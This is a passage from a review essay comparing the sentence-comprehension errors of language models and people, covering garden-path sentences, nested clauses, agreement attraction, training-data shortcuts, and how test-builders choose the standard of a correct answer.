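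A comma makes a better control, because it removes the misleading structure without changing the word order. Ding (2026) used this control with open models of up to 70 billion parameters in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*. When asked whether the man hunted the deer, the models answered "yes" much more often after "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" than after the same sentence with a comma following "hunted". The event is equally likely in both versions, so a guess about what hunters do can't explain the difference. The models also answered "yes" more often when the misleading stretch was longer, as people did in the experiment with Harry's steak.

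Ding then looked at what the models wrote next. In a 2006 experiment, people had to complete an opening such as "While the nurse washed" right after a garden-path sentence. They gave the verb an object 33.6% of the time after a garden path and 29.1% of the time after the version with a comma, so the reading they had just been forced to give up still influenced their next sentence.

When Ding ran the same comparison on models, most of the Llama and Qwen models seemed to do the opposite. Llama-3.1-70B supplied an object 17.6 percentage points less often after a garden path. This happened because models that had read a garden-path sentence with no comma often wrote another garden-path sentence without a comma, in up to 29% of completions, and those completions counted as having no object. The human participants had spoken their answers, which therefore contained no punctuation. Without these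 completions, all 12 models in this part of the study showed the human effect, with a median of 10 points. A direct copy of the human experiment would have missed this shared effect.

The models' tendency to answer "yes" and the influence of the abandoned reading on later text are both signs of a lingering misreading, but they were not positively related across items. They don't measure the same thing, so a test-builder who finds one can't assume the other is present.

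People and models differ more in how much difficulty they have when the first reading fails. People slow down sharply at "ran", the word that rules that reading out. If reading time depends on how unexpected a word is, a model's surprisal at that word should predict the delay. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, found that surprisal could not account for the slowdown in any of the models they tested. Ding notes that other researchers have closed this gap with specially trained models. But an ordinary model can give the same wrong answer as people without having the same difficulty at "ran".

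### Nested clauses

GPT-5 and o3 each scored 98% on double centre-embedding, while people scored 32.3%. But the question was always about the innermost clause. In "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", the words "the teacher that the student liked" appear together, so a model can work out whom the student liked without knowing who called or who sat.

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) uses 9,720 questions on sentences with one to six nested clauses, and asks about every noun in each sentence. Half the sentences describe likely events, such as a dog chasing a cat, and half describe unlikely ones, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". The two halves have the same grammar, so a reader who relied on grammar alone would do equally well on both.

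The accuracy of three models from 2025, running without extended reasoning, fell from about 80% on sentences with one nested clause to between 24% and 52% on sentences with six. With one or two nested clauses, the models did about as well on unlikely events as on likely ones. With three or more, they did better on likely events, by an average of more than nine points at six clauses. The difference was largest on questions such as "What did the dog do?", where accuracy across all levels of nesting was 78.8% for likely events and 51.2% for unlikely ones.

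Reasoning helped a great deal. On sentences with six nested clauses and unlikely events, it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the easiest questions from 43.0% to 91.9%. It also introduced some errors. When asked how many people or things a sentence mentioned, Claude and DeepSeek sometimes found the right number and then abandoned it as they kept reasoning.

Madhusudan and colleagues have too little human evidence for their conclusion that plausibility affects people less consistently than it affects models. They tested 24 volunteers on eight sentences, with three people per sentence, so each human percentage is based on 18 answers about a single sentence. For likely events, accuracy was 39% with three nested clauses and 72% with four. A difference between the two sentences explains this more easily than people being better at understanding deeper nesting. The much larger garden-path study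 had already shown that people rely heavily on plausibility.

The safest comparison between people and models uses sentences with two nested clauses, where people often fail and strong models usually succeed. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reports that, in their own writing, many of the most advanced models use grammatical English constructions that people rarely write and have trouble understanding.

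### Agreement with the wrong noun

The most detailed comparison for agreement attraction uses reading times and surprisal instead of questions. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) compares reading times published by Wagers and colleagues with the surprisal of the same verbs in 11 open models, none larger than about 4 billion parameters.

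Their first set of sentences resembles the one about the key and the cabinets. People read the ungrammatical "were" faster in "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly were designed" than in the version with "poster". The plural noun also lowered the surprisal of "were" in all 11 models, by an average of 2.4 bits, which makes the wrong verb about five times as probable. Like people, the models showed little or no such effect when the verb was correct.

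Nine of the models also showed an effect that Wagers and colleagues did not find in readers. After a plural subject, as in "The slogans on the poster was", the singular noun "poster" made the wrong verb "was" less surprising. This effect may not be unique to models. Von der Malsburg and Padó point out that researchers have rarely tested readers on such sentences and that two studies of speech did find the effect.

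The second set gave clearer differences. In "The marines who the officer want to promote", the verb should agree with "officer", and the misleading noun, "marines", comes earlier in the sentence. Human readers behaved as they had with the first set, but the models disagreed with people and with one another. The three XGLM models did not show the basic human effect.

None of the 11 models reproduced the whole human pattern, and ten also showed an effect in the wrong direction on correct sentences. For those ten, "want" was easier to predict in "The marine who the officers want to promote" than in the version with "marines". Theories of attraction allow a noun of the wrong number to make the correct verb harder to process, but they don't explain why it would make the verb easier.

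On a test made only of sentences like the first set, all of these models would have looked human-like. The study doesn't show whether today's largest models behave the same way. Von der Malsburg and Padó chose small and medium-sized models because earlier work had found that these match human reading times best. Even so, the two Gemma models, one of them the largest in the study, differed most from people on the second set.

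A related illusion involves facts instead of grammar. *When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, translated from Dutch, in which Megan eats a yellow pear but not a green apple, and the next morning "again" eats an apple. The word "again" makes no sense, because she hadn't eaten an apple before. Dutch readers nevertheless read such passages faster when the earlier text mentions an apple than when it mentions only pears, and in one experiment they also rated the versions that mention an apple as more acceptable.

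All ten models in the study, six trained mainly on Dutch and four multilingual, showed the same ordering. They gave "apple" the lowest probability when no apple had come up before, and a higher one when the text had mentioned the apple Megan didn't eat. The models may share the illusion, but a simpler explanation is that language models tend to give a higher probability to any word that has already appeared in the text, as Takmaz and colleagues acknowledge. The passages differ in whether "apple" has already appeared, so they can't show whether a model has lost track of what Megan ate or is just more likely to repeat the word.

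### Current models on simple tasks

The strongest model in any of these sentence studies is GPT-5, which is now more than a year old. The closest human comparison for the models of late 2026 is a much more general test, described in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at Google collected short tasks that most people can do, such as counting objects in a picture, following simple rules or answering a question that contains a false assumption. The final test has 544 tasks, comprising 136 originals and three variants of each.

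The best of the 18 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% correctly on a single attempt. Gemini 4 Carbon reached 95.6% and Claude Fable 5.2 93.4%. People got 90.8% on the 136 originals. The leading models are therefore at least human-level on this material by the usual measure, average accuracy.

The researchers compared accuracy in the 19 categories that had enough tasks and found that categories harder for people tended to be easier for models (rank correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Models did poorly on counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the easiest categories for people.

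That figure needs some care, for three reasons:

- The researchers kept a task only if at least one of several earlier models had failed it, and they looked for tasks that people would find easy. That selection favours differences between people and models, so ordinary tasks might show a weaker contrast.
- More than half of the tasks include a picture, and mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of the models' wrong answers. Only 18 of the 136 originals belong to the group for reasoning and language.
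- The human scores come from 315 candidate tasks, while the model scores come from the 136 that survived checking. Only the order of the categories is comparable.

Kelly and colleagues partly answer the last objection. They ran all 315 candidate tasks on the five models they had used while writing them, and the broad categories came out in the same order. Models scored 89% on the final tasks that all four human testers had solved and 93% on those that one tester had missed. Human agreement therefore did not predict which tasks would be easy for models, although the researchers had already removed the tasks that people found hardest.

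A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong human answers to mistakes by the person and only four to the task or its answer key. A later check removed 115 of the 251 remaining groups of tasks, in some cases because the wording was ambiguous or the key was wrong, so the reviewer may have trusted the key too readily.

In 8% of the models' wrong answers, the model responded to a familiar version of the question and overlooked what had changed. For example, a model gave the textbook solution to a well-known riddle after the researchers had changed the condition that solution depends on. The category also includes accepting a false assumption, which people do too. When asked about an event that never happened, three of the four human testers named a real treaty. The researchers used another AI model to sort the errors, so the 8% is approximate.

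### Which errors are shared

Whether an error counts as human-only depends on which models are compared. Weak models also fail on nested clauses and on the example of the banker and the barber, while stronger models do better than people. Calling an error model-only is risky because researchers may never have looked for it in people. One example is the error in which a singular noun makes "was" sound better after "the slogans".

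| Error | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the first reading of a garden path | Yes | Yes, but GPT-5 mostly avoids it with high reasoning |
| Accepting "were" after "the slogan on the posters" | Yes | Yes, in all 11 models tested |
| Accepting "again" because of a similar event that didn't happen | Yes | Apparently, though repetition of a word may explain it |
| Mixing up the banker and the barber | Yes | Weaker models only |
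| Losing track of two nested clauses | Yes | Rare in strong models, which have more trouble with deeper nesting |
| Expecting a correct verb more because another noun has the wrong number | Not found | Yes, in 10 of 11 small and medium-sized models |
| Giving the familiar answer to an altered riddle | No comparable figures | Yes, occasionally even in current models |

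## Why models make different errors

People misread difficult sentences because their memory is limited, because they stop analysing too early, or because they make a sensible guess about what the writer meant. Language models sometimes give the same wrong answers, but they learn from far more text than anyone could read, are trained mainly to predict words, and have exact access to every earlier word. Each of these differences can cause errors or prevent them. Some of these explanations have strong evidence, while others have little.

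### Shortcuts learned from training data

"The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", although the first sentence contains every word of the second. A program that only compared words would get this wrong. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS to find out whether models were doing something similar. In each of its 30,000 items, the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. It follows from the premise in half of the items and doesn't in the other half. HANS targets three shortcuts:

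| The model assumes that a premise entails | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| any unbroken stretch of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| any complete grammatical unit inside it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

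These shortcuts usually work on the models' training data. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, which contains 392,702 labelled sentence pairs. The word-matching shortcut gives the right answer for 2,158 of those pairs and the wrong answer for 261. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care" and "I care"). A model could handle those with a separate rule about "not" and keep the shortcut for everything else.

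All four models did well on MNLI's own test, with BERT scoring highest at 84%. On HANS they answered "entailment" almost every time, so they were nearly perfect when that was right and mostly below 10% when it was wrong. BERT got every item wrong when the subject and object changed places ("The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor"). Yet it had done well on agreement tests, which require a model to tell subjects from objects. BERT probably had the information, but training on MNLI had done little to teach it to use that information for inference.

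McCoy and colleagues also gave HANS items to 95 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, and to three linguists. The crowdworkers scored 76% and the linguists 97%. The crowdworkers were right 75% of the time when the hypothesis followed and 77% of the time when it didn't, so they didn't generally favour "entailment". Overall accuracy alone would not have revealed this, because a model that got every entailment right and 52% of the other items right would also score 76%, but all its errors would be wrong answers of "entailment".

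Despite this balance, people may sometimes use these shortcuts. HANS includes garden-path sentences such as "Before the actors presented the professors advised the manager", which tend to mislead people into answering "entailment", and mistakes on other items could have offset those errors in the totals. The 76% also comes from fairly careful workers, because the researchers excluded 105 others who had missed at least one of ten very easy items.

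The best evidence that the training data caused the models' errors is that most of the errors disappeared when the researchers added 30,000 new items built like those in HANS, about 8% of the size of MNLI. The main exception was a model that had no access to word order. In a further experiment, the researchers left some sentence types out of the added data. BERT handled some of the missing types well but scored 0% on passive sentences that did entail their hypothesis. All the passives in the added data were non-entailments, so BERT had probably replaced its old shortcut with a new one, treating passives as non-entailments.

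Chance in training also affects which errors a model makes. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the examples and the starting values of the final layer. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI items, but their scores on the HANS items with subject and object swapped ranged from 0% to 66%. Results from one trained model therefore may not hold for others trained the same way.

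BERT still fails on HANS with the usual training. *UNMASK* (2026) reports average scores between 1% and 10% on the three groups of non-entailment items. The most successful correction that left entailment scores intact raised the non-entailment averages to 55%, 19% and 35%.

Newer and larger models do better on HANS if they see a worked example first. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six Llama and Mistral models on HANS and four other inference tests. The models did poorly on HANS with no examples and much better with one, and the gains levelled off at about ten. The models probably had not memorised the answers, since the researchers found almost no HANS items in the training text they checked. A single example can hardly teach English grammar, so some of the failures without an example probably came from not recognising the task. All six were base models,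 without the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. The near-zero scores of 2019 are weak evidence about the chatbots of 2026, although they are good evidence about models trained on one lopsided dataset.

### A pull towards probable text

Training on next-word prediction rewards a model for producing likely text. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) predicted that this training would affect models even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

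One of their eleven tasks was decoding rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Moving every letter back 13 places decodes any message, whether it is sensible or nonsense. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages taken from news articles but only 13% of word strings like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

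McCoy and colleagues explain the difference with Bayes' rule, which also underlies noisy-channel inference:

P(output | input) ∝ P(output) × P(input | output)

Only one output fits a given coded message, so the last term would determine the answer if the network had learned the cipher perfectly. A network that has learned it imperfectly leaves some probability on several outputs, and P(output) then favours the most ordinary one. The researchers claim only that a model's answers should look as if it calculated these two terms separately, not that it does so.

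That account also predicts which wrong answers will appear. The researchers took ordinary sentences, changed one word in each and encoded the result. When GPT-4 decoded "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", it replaced "owl" with "own". On such items, GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 gave the usual word more often than the correct one. These errors are better evidence for the account than the drop from 51% to 13%, because shuffled words might be harder for other reasons.

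How common a task is also affects how many errors a model makes. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which web pages mention about 150 times less often. Web pages mention ascending and descending order for numbers about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% for ascending and 80% for descending, so sorting backwards is not in itself difficult for the model.

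Models that reason before answering make fewer of these errors. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's o1-preview decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable. On most tasks, it did almost equally well on the common and rare versions, but the gap returned when the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i". Some of the effect also appeared in the length of its reasoning rather than in its accuracy. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time, but it produced far more reasoning text for the second letters.

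o1-preview is now two years old, and a current model might decode nearly every message. The amount of reasoning it needed could still show the same pull. The altered riddles to which current models sometimes give the familiar answer fit this explanation as well.

The effect is well established for models up to 2024. The evidence covers many tasks and includes predictions about particular errors. It is less certain that the effect separates models from people, because McCoy and colleagues did not give people the same items, though they suspect that people show most of these effects to a smaller degree. Since the effect comes from the text of the answer, it should matter more on a test that asks for a paraphrase or a corrected sentence than on one that asks for "yes" or "no".

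### Perfect memory for words

Nearly all current language models are transformers. When a transformer processes a word, it uses a mechanism called attention to draw on stored information about every earlier word in the text, and this information does not fade. Oh and Linzen (2025) argue in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that this explains why models avoid some human errors. In "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", a person has to remember three animals and work out which ate the malt. A transformer may be able to look up all three at once. Oh and Linzen also report that transformers make far fewer agreement attraction errors than people.

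If good memory makes models unlike people, weakening it should make them more like people. *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like* (2022) reports that deleting distant words from a model's input made its predictions fit human reading times better. That supports the argument, but the paper also mentions that eye movements may mostly reflect shallow, local reading. In that case, a model with shortened input would match reading times better than it matched human understanding.

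Models often get garden-path sentences wrong, although good memory should help with these too. Amouyal and colleagues found this surprising because the model's input contains both the whole sentence and the question.

One conjectured explanation is that perfect memory preserves the first reading along with the words. A typical transformer processes text from left to right and does not revise what it has stored. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", it stores information about "the deer" before it reaches "ran", when the deer still seems to be what the man hunted. What it stores from "ran" onwards can reflect the correct reading, but it can still draw on the earlier, uncorrected information when it answers a question about hunting.

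Ding provides the closest evidence. A garden-path sentence affected what models wrote next about three quarters as much as a sentence in which the deer really was the object. Ding then replaced the stored information about "the deer" with information from another version of the sentence. In the models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, this removed almost all of the effect. The wrong reading was therefore still stored where the conjecture predicts.

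But affecting later text is different from causing a wrong answer about the sentence itself. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, found that when models answer a follow-up question about a garden-path sentence, they do not reuse the internal features involved in reading it. This counts against the conjecture, at least for the small models they studied.

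Showing the model the sentence twice in a row could help test the conjecture. The model would process the second "the deer" after it had already read "ran", so wrong answers should become much less common if the conjecture is right. Reasoning at length may help for a similar reason, because a model that restates the sentence processes it again after reading the ending. That would fit GPT-5's large gain on garden paths, though longer reasoning changes many other things too.

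Memory might also explain why models show so little difficulty at "ran". Oh and Linzen suggest that models can keep several readings open at once, so none of them is unexpected. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* tested this idea with models that could keep only a limited number of readings. Stricter limits increased the difficulty, but it stayed far below the human level even when a model held only the wrong reading. The paper concludes that people probably do extra work to repair the sentence, which word prediction does not capture.

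### Small errors that add up

Models also fail on long, repetitive tasks even when they have the right method. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, attribute this to small errors in attention that accumulate over the length of the task. At each step of a long addition, for example, only two digits and a carry matter, but the model also gives a little weight to irrelevant digits. Once the combined error passes a threshold, the model produces a wrong digit.

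To turn this into a formula, Raju and Netrapalli assume that the error can point in q independent directions, that its size in each direction follows a bell curve, and that the width of the curve grows in proportion to the length of the task, c. The accuracy a is then the probability that the total error stays below the threshold:

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here r measures the noise relative to the threshold. Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole, and γ is the same integral stopped at a finite point. If there are two directions of error (q = 2), the formula reduces to

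a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

The table uses an invented noise level of r = 0.001. For comparison, its last column assumes that each step has the same small, independent chance of a slip, and that chance is set so that both columns agree at length 20.

| Length of task | Accuracy if errors build up | Accuracy if slips are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | almost 100% | 96% |
| 20 | 92% | 92% |
| 40 | 46% | 84% |
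| 60 | 24% | 77% |

When errors build up, the model does almost perfectly on short tasks but gets worse quickly as they get longer. Someone who saw only the results for lengths 10 and 60 might conclude that the model can't follow the method, although only the length has changed.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. It fitted most of the results well, but the formula for independent slips did not. In one task, the models had to list moves in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Their accuracy collapsed on long lists even though the prompt gave them a simple rule for every move.

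The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. The researchers suspected that the model was switching between methods for numbers of different lengths. When they made it follow one method step by step, the formula fitted again.

The researchers chose r and q separately to match each set of results, so a good fit doesn't prove that attention is the cause. They also report that a different assumption about how errors grow fits about as well. For more direct evidence, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash multiply numbers after labeling each digit with its place, which should make it easier to attend to the right one. Flash then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. But the labels also changed the method of calculation, so sharper attention may not be the only reason.

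The formula is for tasks that repeat the same operation on a small set of symbols. Accuracy also falls with length on sentences with many nested clauses, but the formula has no term for plausibility, which strongly affected the models' answers on those sentences.

### How agreement errors appear during training

A model's agreement errors change as it learns. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tracked these errors in small models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using copies saved at many points in ten training runs for each size. They compared the probabilities of the correct and incorrect verb after openings such as "The athlete near the bikes".

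For "is" and "are", the models went through three stages:

1. They gave "is" a higher probability after almost every opening, probably because "is" is the more common word. This is the "always singular" shortcut that Marvin and Linzen had designed their test to catch.
2. They began to follow the word just before the verb. Accuracy rose sharply for "The athletes near the bikes" and fell for "The athlete near the bikes", so attraction errors appeared.
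3. They improved on all the openings.

Early on, models favored the plural form of verbs such as "admire", whose plural is more common. Average accuracy hid most of these changes, because gains on some openings cancelled out losses on others.

Michaelov and Arnett suggest that models first learn how common each word is, then which words tend to follow each other, and then longer patterns. A model in the second stage will accept "The key to the cabinets are" because "are" often follows a plural noun. The leading explanation of readers' errors is that they search their memory for the subject and find the wrong noun, but a model can make this error without any such search.

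Such a model should also produce "The keys to the cabinet is", an error that the students in Bock and Miller's experiment seldom made.

Michaelov and Arnett describe their study as exploratory. It covers only English and small models, and it doesn't prove that the attraction errors of a fully trained model are left over from the second stage. The nearest noun also can't fully explain later errors. In sentences like "The marines who the officer want to promote", the misleading noun is several words away from the verb, but it still affected the models that von der Malsburg and Padó tested.

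### When people and models make the same error

So far the causes have mostly pushed models away from people. Belief bias does the opposite. It is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, when the task is to judge whether the conclusion follows. Compare these two arguments:

- All flowers need water. All roses need water. Therefore all roses are flowers.
- All flowers need water. All cats need water. Therefore all cats are flowers.

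The two arguments have the same form, and neither is valid, since needing water doesn't make something a flower. But the first is much easier to accept because its conclusion is true.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave people and models arguments of this general kind. Both did better when logic and believability pointed to the same answer, but the resemblance was incomplete. They also used the Wason selection task, in which respondents decide which cards to turn over to check a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The large models did much better than people on this task, and people's errors followed a distinct pattern.

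People and models may give the same answers for different reasons. A model may favour "all roses are flowers" because such a sentence is more probable as text, an effect that *Embers of Autoregression* describes. A person may check the argument less carefully because the conclusion already seems right, and so accept it. Both would make the same mistake on the argument about roses and avoid it on the one about cats.

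Conclusions that are obviously true but that people rarely write, such as "No teapots are judges", could help separate these explanations. If the model's bias depends on the probability of the text, it should be weaker for the teapots than for the roses. If it depends on whether the statement is true, it should be similar for both. Giving people less time would test the other explanation, since their bias should grow if careful checking normally holds it back.

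McCoy and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which people read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle. GPT-4's change of "owl" to "own" when decoding a message looks similar, and Bayes' rule can describe both. But a reader has good reason to think the writer of the candle sentence made a mistake, whereas GPT-4 had no need to guess because the letters of the coded message determine the answer.

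McCoy and colleagues therefore recommend studying a model's own sources of difficulty before asking how humanlike it is. Researchers who use only tests designed for people will mostly find errors that people make. For example, a psychologist studying human readers would have little reason to write an item about "a bridge of their owl".

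## Choosing the standard of correctness

A test designer who knows where people and models go wrong still has to decide which answer to score as correct. In their study of seven difficult structures, Amouyal and colleagues showed people and models the sentence "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" and asked "Can you ignore head injuries?" There are at least five ways to choose the correct answer.

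| Standard | How the test-builder finds the right answer | Right answer about head injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | Work out what the grammar and word meanings strictly say | Yes |
| Expert | Ask people who study the language | Usually yes, though some linguists accept both readings |
| Majority | Take the answer most people give | No |
| Distributional | Record how many people give each answer | A mixture, with "no" more common |
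| Intended meaning | Work out what the writer most probably wanted to say | Very probably no |

### Rules and experts

Under the literal standard, a respondent earns the point for following the grammar, even if hardly anyone else does. Marvin and Linzen scored agreement this way, and Amouyal and colleagues did the same for the head injury question. The answer key doesn't depend on who took the test. If every respondent misread a sentence the same way, they would all score zero on it, whereas a majority vote would give them all full marks.

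Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, reject the view of language behind this standard. They think speakers know a huge network of constructions (learned pairings of a form with a use), few of which behave like rules in algebra. Green tea is closer to yellow than green, although a simple rule for colour words would make it green. "Anne is more cheerful than Bob" implies that Bob is less cheerful than Anne, but nobody applies the same rule to "Anne is more cheerful than careful". A test-builder who generates an answer key from such rules will mark some good readings wrong.

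Weissweiler and colleagues allow for constructions that behave like rules, as a limiting case. Subject-verb agreement in standard English is close to that, so their objection matters more for tests of meaning. They might say that the head injury sentence belongs to a construction with its own conventional meaning, as an idiom does. But "No mistake is too small to be corrected" has the same form, and people read it literally. If the form had one fixed popular meaning, that sentence would mean that mistakes should never be corrected.

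The expert standard relies on people who have studied the problem. Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, defends a version called "normative evaluation", in which experts build controlled test sets that express how someone ought to do the task. Linzen was worried about tests whose items come from the same source as the models' training data. When researchers asked crowdworkers to write a sentence that contradicts another, the workers often just added "not". Models learned to answer "contradiction" whenever they saw a negation and scored well on further items from the same workers. An expert can deliberately write items where this rule fails, such as "The man is awake", which entails "The man is not sleeping".

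Linzen wanted models to generalise as people do, from a similar amount of experience. The experts are meant to describe what people do when they handle the task well, which leaves out the errors people characteristically make.

Experts aren't typical speakers, however. Weissweiler and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Ewa Dąbrowska in which laypeople's judgments of some complex sentences depended more on the particular words than linguists' judgments did. An answer key written by experts may therefore reflect habits that linguists picked up in training. But experts can give reasons for a label that other people can check, while a count of votes comes without reasons.

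Switching from fixed labels to human judgments has helped reverse a finding about language models. Weissweiler and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Dentella and colleagues that compared models' answers with fixed labels of acceptable and unacceptable, and found a poor match. Hu and colleagues later compared the models' probabilities with the human judgments from the same study and found a strong positive correlation. They also changed how they got answers from the models, so the reversal can't be attributed to the new standard alone.

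### What people answer

Ying and colleagues argue that calling a model human-like requires an answer key made from human responses. In their study, people agreed with the existing keys only about 70% of the time on items from nine published tests. Where most people reject the key's answer, matching the key is poor evidence that a model resembles people.

The majority standard is the simplest way to use human responses, but it discards the less common answers. Suppose that on every question in a test, 70% of people answer "no" and 30% answer "yes". A model that always answers "no" scores 100% by the majority standard, while a model that answers "no" 70% of the time scores 70%. Under the distributional standard, the second model matches people exactly and the first is 30 percentage points away.

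Ying and colleagues prefer the distributional standard for models meant to represent a population. They recommend comparing the whole spread of answers, using established measures of the distance between two distributions, and explaining any clusters in it.

A model can match the spread of people's answers without answering like any one of them. Ying and colleagues discuss "the Dress", a photograph of a dress whose colours people saw very differently, each sure of what they saw. A model that is split between the colours could match the population's answers but not the certainty of anyone in it. They propose a model that can take on the characteristics of different people and answer consistently as each of them. The population's spread should then come from combining these simulated people.

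The main objection to both standards based on human answers is that they reward a model for copying people's mistakes. Ying and colleagues concede that there is "no clear answer" about whether AI should have human cognitive limitations. They would keep racial and gender prejudice out of models, but they point out that some biases help people make decisions, and that a model without human biases can't accurately represent human behaviour.

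In *NLP representations from a perspective of human cognition*, Ettinger (2019) thought it made sense for language systems to emulate the endpoint of human comprehension, but that it was "not clear" they should emulate people's errors or the early stages of human processing.

Brain recordings show how different those early stages can be. An electrical response called the N400 is usually larger when a word is unexpected. In one experiment, people read "The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had served" or a version with "customer" and "waitress" swapped. People asked to finish such sentences take account of who would serve whom, but the swap hardly changed the N400 to "served". Ettinger also simulated the results of another N400 experiment with a program that averages numerical representations of the words in a passage. The program ignores word order, so it can't distinguish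 who served whom, yet its results resemble people's early responses.

Ettinger's proposal rules out rewarding models for this kind of resemblance. It helps less with garden-path sentences or sentences about head injuries, where the suspected error is many people's final interpretation. Deciding which final interpretations are errors requires one of the other standards.

### What the writer meant

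Under the intended-meaning standard, a respondent earns the point for recovering the message the writer most probably had in mind. Noisy-channel inference gives this standard a mathematical form. Weissweiler and colleagues also support it with the philosopher Paul Grice's older idea that listeners assume speakers are trying to be relevant and helpful, and so look for a sensible meaning in whatever they hear. If someone says that a boy is depressed and then that he is not depressed, listeners may conclude that he is sad but not clinically depressed, or that his doctors disagree. Most wouldn't call the statements a contradiction, so a natural language inference test with "contradiction" as the correct answer would mark them wrong even though they understood the speaker.

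Test items rarely have a real speaker, so the test-builder has to guess what an imaginary writer meant, and some sentences offer few clues. One of the depth-charge items from Amouyal and colleagues is "No crime is too petty to be pardoned". Read literally, it allows a pardon for every crime. The popular reading of such sentences would forbid pardons even for petty crimes. People hold both views, so the test-builder can't use plausibility to tell which one the writer meant.

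A test-builder can reduce the problem by saying who wrote the sentence and why. Instructions also affect which standard people follow. Weissweiler and colleagues note that people can treat "red X" as any X that is red when told to, even though they know that red hair is closer to orange. The same person can therefore give a literal answer in a logic class and an intended-meaning answer in conversation, and be correct both times.

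### Who can call a common answer wrong?

Psychologists and philosophers were arguing about this problem long before anyone tested language models. Experiments had shown that many people break the rules of logic and probability. In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen replied that no experiment could show ordinary people to be fundamentally irrational. Cohen thought that ordinary people's considered intuitions justify the rules of reasoning, much as speakers' judgments justify a linguist's grammar, so people's underlying competence can't conflict with those rules. On his view, wrong answers must come from lapses, missing knowledge, questions that work like optical illusions, or experimenters who applied the wrong rule.

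Cohen's argument is even more convincing for language than for logic, since only the usage of English speakers makes "is" the right verb after "the key to the cabinets". But the argument defends only people's considered judgments, and many characteristic errors are first impressions. People who reflect on the cabinets sentence soon agree that "are" is wrong, so on Cohen's view the grammar book is right. The head injury sentence is harder because people often fail to see its literal meaning even after reflection. The best argument for calling the popular reading an error is that speakers accept the literal reading of the sentence about mistakes, so to be consistent they must accept the literal reading of this one too.

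In *Individual Differences in Reasoning* (2000), Keith Stanovich and Richard West looked for evidence that could settle such disputes. They found that on many reasoning tasks, people who scored higher on cognitive ability tests gave the textbook answer more often. On a few tasks this link was missing or reversed, which they took as a reason to suspect that the textbook norm was wrong or that participants had understood the task differently.

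A test-builder could check whether skilled, careful readers agree with the answer key more often than other readers do. On the HANS inference test, linguists did much better than crowdworkers, which fits the view that the crowdworkers made errors. But linguists have studied the distinctions that HANS tests, so their agreement with a key written by experts may partly reflect shared training.

In *Subtracting "Ought" from "Is"* (2011), Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans argued instead that psychologists should describe how people reason and stop grading them, because facts about how people think cannot by themselves establish how people ought to think. A researcher who uses the distributional standard to study human reading can follow this advice, but a test-builder who ranks assistants can't, because the ranking depends on some answers being better than others.

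### The same answers under three standards

The depth-charge results from Amouyal and colleagues show how much the ranking of models can depend on the standard. Their answer key uses the literal reading, and people gave the literal answer 28% of the time. The table scores four models under different standards. The middle column assumes that most people gave the non-literal answer to every item, and the last column gives the difference between each model's rate of literal answers and the human rate.

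| Model | Literal standard | Majority standard | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (low reasoning) | 83% | 17% | 0.55 |
| Llama-1B | 80% | 20% | 0.52 |
| Llama-11B-Instruct | 33% | 67% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 68% | 0.04 |

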